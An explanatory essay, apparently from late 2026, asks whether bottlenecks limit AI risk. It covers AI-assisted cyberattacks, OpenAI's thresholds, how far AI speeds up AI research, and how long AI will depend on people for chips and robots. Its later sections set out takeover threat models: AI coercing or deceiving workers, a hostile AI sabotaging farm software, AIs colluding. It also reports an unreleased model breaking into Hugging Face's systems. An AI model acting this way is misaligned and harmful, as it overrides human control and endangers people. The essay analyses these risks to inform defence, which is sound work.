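Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. But the lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence about progress on individual steps.

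### The attacks of autumn 2026

In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

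Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC's post noted that none of the weaknesses exploited was new and that the AI agents' tools gave typical attackers no capability they had lacked before. The attackers used software originally designed for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

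These attackers could skip one of the hardest steps, finding a new flaw, because many organisations had not fixed old ones. AI eased a different bottleneck, the human labour needed to try familiar attacks on many targets. Someone who looked only at whether AI could invent new attacks would have missed this.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks may be larger than the rise in attacks overall, since some attackers have probably switched from older methods. Cheaper access to models or the spread of one popular attack tool could explain why the rise began in September, even if AI had not recently become much more capable.

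The NCSC's remarks about familiar weaknesses concern typical attackers, so they are weak evidence about the most capable ones. In December the agency published a warning with a more urgent title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It covers all organisations and is based on the continuing progress of the leading models.

The O-ring argument explains particular routes of computer attack better than it supports reassurance about computer attacks in general. Some steps are still hard, such as evading an alert security team. But attackers can choose victims who don't have such a team, and AI makes it easier to look for them.

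### Bottlenecks in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes the removal of bottlenecks in its test for dangerous models. It sets High and Critical thresholds for several kinds of capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development.

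*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document's second version, quotes the High threshold for computer attacks. A model reaches this threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks, again automatically.

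Because the definition includes "scaling", a model could qualify by making familiar attacks much cheaper, which is the change the NCSC described in the autumn. The second example requires both finding and exploiting flaws, so a model that was superb at exploiting them but could not find them would not meet it. But meeting either example is enough, so the definition also allows for attackers who can choose between routes.

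It is less clear how to identify the existing bottlenecks. Suppose a model automates every technical step but always sets off alarms. It has removed a bottleneck only for attacks on companies that ignore their alarms. OpenAI decides which kind of company counts as "reasonably hardened."

The biological threshold instead depends on whether a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The laboratory trial made a similar comparison, because its internet-only group could not use chatbots.

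The second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this came after OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might be at the Critical level for computer attacks, and after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

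On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This finding is evidence against the claim that AI can't do the hard technical steps of a computer attack.

Tools and access remain necessary, so withholding them from a model is still a useful defence. But OpenAI's thresholds apply only to its own models, and some of the attackers the NCSC described in November used cheap open models that anyone can run.

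## Whether automated AI research removes its own bottlenecks

A weak capability protects people only until it improves. AI companies now use their models for AI research, so the models' strong capabilities could help improve the weak ones. How fast that happens depends partly on whether AI research has its own bottlenecks.

In September 2026, OpenAI described its research as a series of steps, any of which can hold up the rest. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and add the improvement to a main training run. A failed step usually delays a project rather than ending it, because a person can redo the work. It therefore makes more sense to add up the time each step takes than to multiply the steps' success rates.

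### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much a whole job can speed up when only part of it does. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work instantaneous. The other 20 days remain, so the project is at most five times faster. If AI makes those 80 days of work only ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster.

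Making the automated part of research even faster soon stops helping. The limit on the overall speedup stays at fivefold unless AI takes over some of the remaining work. It rises to tenfold if AI does 90% of the work, and to a hundredfold if AI does 99%.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, double the 23% they completed in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were still much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models.

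If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and agents did 46% of the work instantly, under Amdahl's law research could go at most 1.9 times as fast. But the figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If those tasks take up half of researchers' time, the limit falls to 1.3 times. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise since March.

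In another way, the 46% understates the benefit, because an agent that needs one correction can still save a researcher several hours. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. A good estimate of the time saved would include these partial successes and subtract the time people spend checking the results.

AI agents have already eased some bottlenecks. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research software. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements.

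Research judgment is harder to automate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. One researcher had no confidence that people's advantage in ideas would last.

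Checking results could become a bottleneck as AI agents produce more of them. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If AI produces ten times as many promising ideas but people can check only twice as many, most of the ideas will go unused.

### How much faster research has become

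METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes a more direct approach by measuring how fast a company's models improve. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

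The estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

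Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

By Anthropic's own measure, which relies partly on ratings by its model Claude, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go at most 1.4 times as fast. The two estimates can both be right, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

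OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of research. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reader of the company's charts pointed out that researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If similar tools had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a large effect at OpenAI too. The researchers might be running larger or better experiments, so a flat count doesn't rule out faster progress. But the count would also level off if they had run out of computing power for experiments.

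Another set of OpenAI data points towards acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 of the company's models predict text that they did not see in training. The models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better research could each explain some of this acceleration. All the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the result doesn't show that the models improved as quickly at anything other than code.

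None of these measures shows how fast AI's weakest capabilities are improving. METR's estimate covers clearly defined tasks, which models were already good at. The average benchmark score might have risen twice as fast as before while a laboratory skill improved no faster.

### Researchers and computing power

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or agents to design them. If research labour and computing power are strong complements, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for available computers. If the two are good enough substitutes, AI could improve AI training methods, producing better AI researchers, and progress could accelerate without any new chips. Economists call this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

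The elasticity of substitution makes an enormous difference here. This table shows what happens to research output if computing power stays the same and research labour grows, in a constant-elasticity function that gives the two inputs equal weight:

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
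| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price halves and computing power per employee rises sixfold, the elasticity is about 2.6, and if computing power per employee doesn't change, the elasticity is zero.

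Their main calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power and labour looked like good substitutes. An alternative calculation gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean the two inputs can't replace each other at all.

The calculations give different results because they measure different inputs. The main one counts computing power, while the alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing power, but its largest models also need ten times as much. It has far more computing power per researcher but can run only as many of these large experiments as before. By this measure, the price of experiments has risen faster than wages, yet companies spend a growing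 share of their money on experiments. If companies could easily use researchers in place of experiments, that share would have fallen.

The data can't show which calculation is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. By holding it constant, they also assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. If that number did change, the alternative estimate could be badly wrong.

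Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually produce explosive progress. They consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is possible but still depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

In a 2025 post, Tom Davidson replied to the compute objection that better researchers can learn more from the same computing power by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on small models first. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power that one full-size experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu's result could change if AI researchers kept getting better at this, but not if they were only as good at it as people are.

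Small experiments can also be misleading because, as Whitfill and Wu note, a method that works well for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, might work badly for the much larger GPT-4. Davidson's reply is therefore strongest for improvements that work similarly at every model size.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find computing power scarcer than staff. In the company's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents. In one week in August, new security rules cut the computing power that OpenAI gave to one kind of training for Astra-class models by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so people had plenty of other uses for it. But neither observation shows how well a large amount of AI labour could make up for a shortage of computing power.

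### How fast the human tasks disappear

Research labour has weak links too, because AI can do some research tasks and not others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual models measure research labour as a single quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Kremer ruled out the same kind of replacement in his example, where several mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef.

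Tadepalli includes among these models a 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Tadepalli says it doesn't separate the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work AI can do on them. The tasks AI can't yet do therefore matter less than they would in a weak-link model, because more AI labour of the existing kind can make up for AI's inability to do them.

Tadepalli's own model keeps the two apart. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing power to run AI systems that do the work of 900 more, but only on the tasks AI can handle. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, the company gets this much research done, measured in human researchers:

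| Share of research tasks AI can do | With AI labour worth 900 researchers | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 360 | 400 |
| 80% | 900 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, extra AI labour adds little because the human tasks limit total output. When AI can do 90%, learning to do the rest adds nothing unless the company also gets more AI labour. An explosion therefore requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour to keep growing.

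In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour makes research 25 times as productive when 80% of tasks are automated, compared with five times under Amdahl's law. The estimates differ because Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of human work, while the model lets extra work on the automated tasks partly make up for a shortage of human work. If researchers can't think of more experiments, for example, they might have AI analyse every result in far more detail. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to argue that the speed of AI research is limited should therefore explain why such trade-offs are impossible.

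AI never does every research task in this model, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the AI labour that the same computers can supply and the ceiling that the human tasks impose. Tadepalli estimates these returns at 1.07 for AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling, both above the required value of one. These estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals from 0.45 to 2.52 and from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations.

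The amount of AI labour was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. On these estimates, AI systems will become capable of new research tasks soon enough, but they may not become cheap enough to run in sufficient numbers. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, so it could be too high if judgment improves more slowly than the skills METR tests. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so the 49% doesn't account for the limits Whitfill and Wu studied.

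*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for more bottlenecks, including experiments, training and data. It measures the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the effects along it. Suppose a 1% improvement in training methods makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If a shortage of data or computing power cut either effect to zero, the loop would stop, however strong the other effect was.

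Past discoveries also affect how quickly researchers make new ones. If that effect has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.8. Acceleration sustains itself only when the total is above one, so progress then slows unless the company keeps adding people or computing power. If AI got better at choosing experiments and the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04. A modest improvement in one weak ability could therefore change long-run progress, although the first few months would look much the same.

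In a rough calculation with real data, Cunningham and colleagues found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. This figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

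They also point out that fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI researchers improve.

### Abilities that need practice

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, such as improving training methods, from broad ones that are useful elsewhere in the economy. In an explosion of AI research, the narrow capabilities could improve very quickly without the broad ones improving as fast.

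Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks bottlenecks are likely to remain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

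Coding is unusual because the written record contains the work itself, while for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from that kind of record to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

Reed argues that even if automated researchers find ways for AI to learn from much less data, this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Simulations could supply some practice, but researchers in a data centre may not be able to tell whether success in a simulation carries over to the real world. Even in coding, people who maintain software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing software problems. Some information, such as what customers will buy, appears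 only when companies offer them something.

Reed also doesn't expect much from AI that keeps learning after deployment, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

Some weak abilities have nevertheless caught up quickly once developers worked on them. Mathematics did so after it became an obvious barrier, and the leading robot system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months. These cases are evidence that today's uneven pattern of abilities may not last. They are weaker evidence against Reed, who doubts that AI can improve as quickly when nobody has a good test of success. Developers had good tests in both cases, since they can check a proof by computer and see whether a robot has fitted a part.

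Reed claims that the missing abilities will require AI companies to put their models to work in the real economy. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do that anyway, so the argument supports a longer delay rather than a permanent one.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how long AI would take to catch up on a skill it lacks. Suppose AI would need six years to become good at a laboratory skill, with two years of research on training methods and four years of collecting data from real experiments. If research becomes ten times faster, the delay falls only to 4.2 years, because collecting the data still takes four years. If the automated researchers also find a method that needs half as much data, the delay falls to 2.2 years. Faster research can therefore remove much of the delay caused by a shortage of data if it reduces the amount of data needed.

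The delay would also differ between routes to harm. An AI system can practise breaking into software thousands of times inside a data centre, with a program checking whether each attempt worked, whereas growing cells takes days and needs a laboratory. Automated research is therefore likely to remove bottlenecks from computer attacks sooner than from biological ones. A rapid increase in coding ability alone could be dangerous even if Reed is right about everything else.

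## Whether dependence on people and institutions holds back an AI takeover

Even AI systems that outdid people at every kind of research would still depend on people to mine the quartz for their chips, run the chip factories and repair the power lines. This dependence is the most concrete reason to think an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes, is out of reach for now.

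### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes when this dependence would end. AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. The definition covers the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots as well as the models that control them.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR described what this would take. AI systems would first have to keep existing machines running by repairing power stations and eventually replacing worn-out chips. They would also have to grow, and for a while better software might be enough. If a tenth of the chips failed each year but each remaining chip could run 50% more copies, the number of copies would still rise by 35%. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually, after which further growth would require new mines, chip factories and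 power stations.

Very capable AI could still fail this test if people had kept the physical work for themselves. But Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. In January 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

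### Robot control, robot bodies and know-how

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, disagree mainly about the physical world:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When self-sufficient AI becomes more likely than not | Within 10 years | In about 50 years |
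| Chance within 20 years | More than 50% | Less than 10% |
| Main physical obstacle | Controlling robots | Making dexterous robots that last and are cheap to repair |
| People still needed when machines do nearly all the work | Perhaps only thousands | Millions to hundreds of millions |

Lee also gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. His scepticism comes partly from watching delivery robots. Six years earlier he had visited a university where slow, simple robots from the company Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They didn't seem to need any technical breakthrough to do so. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back.

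Lee thinks humanoid robots face the same problems and also lack good hands. Human hands have many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it requires the right force. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype to produce 100 million or more robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

How long robots last matters as much as how many are made. The number of robots at work is roughly the number made each year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. Factories that made 10 million a year could keep 100 million at work if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

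Cotra thinks robots' "brains" are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. She also points out that self-sufficient AI might not use humanoid robots. Very intelligent AI could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the lost workers knew things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that future AI may learn unfamiliar jobs quickly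 by trial and error.

Lee's example is most relevant to an AI that kills everyone suddenly. An AI that kept the workers alive could learn from them first.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Recent tests support Cotra's view that better control can make existing robots much more useful. In the simulated tests by Artificial Analysis, every model controlled the same robot body, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and the second-best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Walking was no longer an obstacle, since every model reached the goal in every navigation episode.

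AI models have quickly become better at controlling real robots too. The robotics company XDOF tests models by having them control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

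Companies are also building models specifically for robots. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The earlier model it was compared with had never succeeded at either task.

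Google also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the trial lasted. At that rate, a robot that did 500 such tasks a day would fail about 20 times, so a person would have to stay nearby. This fits Lee's expectation that machines will do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people will do the rest.

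Harder tasks remain slow and expensive. On a difficult set of tasks with real robots, Playground found that the best language model finished only one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use. If progress since September continued for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only a quarter. Three months of progress is a weak basis for a one-year forecast, especially since most of the recent gain came from two models released within eight days of each other.

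Success rates like these don't weaken Lee's main objection, because they don't measure how long a robot works before it breaks down, and simulated robots don't wear out.

### How fast factories could make robots

Better control would also make robots worth buying in large numbers. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't expect this pace to be a reliable guide to future growth, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

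The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and factories make about 3 million of that kind a year. Even if robot makers bought all of these, they could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year. More cameras or batteries wouldn't raise this limit.

But manufacturers can make more reducers without the ultra-clean rooms that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière think that if robots become so useful that demand surges at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. At a constant 10 million a year, it would take ten years to make 100 million, close to Lee's estimate. Production would probably keep growing, though, so the manufacturing delay could be shorter than he expects.

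Their forecast leaves out robots that build other robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, argues that this feedback could at first double the number of robots in about a year. Each year, American manufacturers add value equal to about half of their physical capital, so factories that only made more factories might double in two years. Running them day and night under better AI management could cut this to a year or less.

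If the number of robots doubled every year, 10 million would become a billion in 6.6 years. Forethought also expects robots to become cheaper to make as their numbers grow, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, reaching a billion would take about 4.7 years.

These estimates start from the point when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they can't show when self-sufficient AI will arrive. They also depend on the answer to Lee's question about repairs. In one of Forethought's calculations, a $100,000 robot does work worth $240,000 a year and pays for itself in about five months. If breakdowns kept it idle half the time, it would need ten months, not counting the cost of repairs.

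Industry could grow a lot before any of this happens. Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, for example through phones that let it watch their work and give advice. It estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, companies would be run three times as well, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. AI could therefore become much more powerful while still needing people. The phones would also record some of the know-how that Lee thinks AI will lack.

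### What dependence does not prevent

The argument from dependence has the same three premises as other arguments about missing capabilities: a lasting takeover needs a working industrial base, AI can't run one, and nothing else would run one for it. The last premise is the weakest, because people already run the industrial base.

Cotra herself warns against relying on this dependence to prevent a takeover. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too, but she thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep control while people still did essential physical work.

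Dependence gives an AI that wants to survive a reason to spare the people it needs. It doesn't prevent the AI from harming them, and it gives no reason to spare anyone else. Cotra guesses that AI currently relies on tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. Including everyone who feeds, teaches and cares for those workers would raise the figure, but even 800 million people would be only about a tenth of the world's population.

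Dependence also does not restrain an AI that does not care whether it survives or that misjudges whom it needs. A person who uses AI to commit mass murder may likewise not care what happens to the chip industry afterwards.

The workers wouldn't have to support the takeover either. AI systems could pay, threaten or deceive them. The engineers who helped Binance's hackers, for example, didn't know they were helping. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and carried out its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

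Refusal to cooperate is a much stronger defence when AI needs many people. Suppose 10 million people have the necessary skills. If AI needs 5 million of them, half have to cooperate, but if it needs 10,000, one in a thousand is enough. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people the AI industry's physical base requires. She thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could decide whether a takeover succeeds.

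Lee replies that the work is too scattered for a small group to do. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole on another continent. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, but that doesn't count workers at the mines, parts suppliers and power stations the factories rely on.

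Dependence gives people one advantage. To make a takeover last, an AI has to keep a long industrial chain working, so people can resist by breaking a single link, for example by cutting off the electricity to its data centres. The advantage shrinks if the AI has its own generators and spare parts, or if the people who might cut the power need it for hospitals and homes.

### Dangers that come before a takeover

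Unlike a takeover, a disaster doesn't require an AI to keep anything running afterwards. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this distinction in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026). He thinks a robot uprising is worth worrying about but not immediate, since AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years and still lacks long-term memory. He considers two other dangers more pressing, neither of which requires a robot army.

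One is a failure of farm machinery. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines run on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it soon. A hostile AI could disable the machines with a malicious update, and by then too few people might know how to repair the code. Smith thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. It may take longer, because countries store grain between harvests, but mills and food factories use software too. He expects that people could call in another company's AI to fix the problem, unless the AIs collude or the hostile one locks everyone out.

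Smith is most afraid of a terrorist who uses AI to design new viruses and then hacks into automated laboratories to make them. He says he doesn't know whether this is possible. The attack has its own bottlenecks, since it needs laboratories that can work without people and designs that succeed without much testing. But Smith expects competition to push people out of any work that machines can do more cheaply, including laboratory work. Laboratory owners who automate to cut costs could then remove the first of these bottlenecks.

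### Slow adoption as protection

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions, and not just physical work, limit how much AI can do. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the slower process by which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did.

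Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. For example, a model that could run a power grid can't cause a blackout by mismanaging the grid unless an operator has put it in charge. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think faster AI research would change less than many people expect.

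Adoption of new technology can be strikingly slow. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

But they don't claim that slow adoption protects people from every harm. They acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about deliberate misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power companies find their own weaknesses, for instance, because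 restrictions on the best models would delay attackers by only a few months.

Their case against losing control of AI is a different argument. It rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems even if those systems don't share human values. Someone could accept their economic forecast and still reject that claim.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They consider resilience the most neglected defence.

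They also want to loosen some of the bottlenecks. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they would ask how to make trials faster instead of just citing them as a reason for slow progress. Removing some bottlenecks to gain AI's benefits can also remove protection against a takeover. Faster trials would do little to help a takeover, but letting AI run power stations without staff could help a great deal.

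### Careless adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, so the caution of hospitals and courts is a poor guide to it. After an update, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to using it as a source of facts.

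According to the reply, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own models and face little regulation. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them.

Each side cites figures to support its view of how fast people adopt AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that headline figures often combine serious uses with mundane ones such as transcribing notes.

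Economic growth depends on how organisations use AI on average, but a single reckless organisation could be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 100 countries' armed forces each have a 2% chance per year of giving AI control over dangerous weapons without proper checks. If their decisions are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one does so within a year, even though the typical force is very careful.

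However, one reckless army wouldn't give AI its own chip industry. To be self-sufficient, AI would also need automated mines, factories and power stations, and the AI Futures Project concedes that adoption faces more barriers in industry, especially where it requires new robots and rebuilt factories. Slow adoption therefore protects more against a lasting takeover than against a disaster.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to help overcome the remaining barriers, partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But AI may not need to be exceptionally persuasive if automation is already in the owners' interests. Cotra expects strong pressure to automate chip factories, because chip supply already limits AI companies. Lee doubts that replacing the workers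 would make the factories run much faster.

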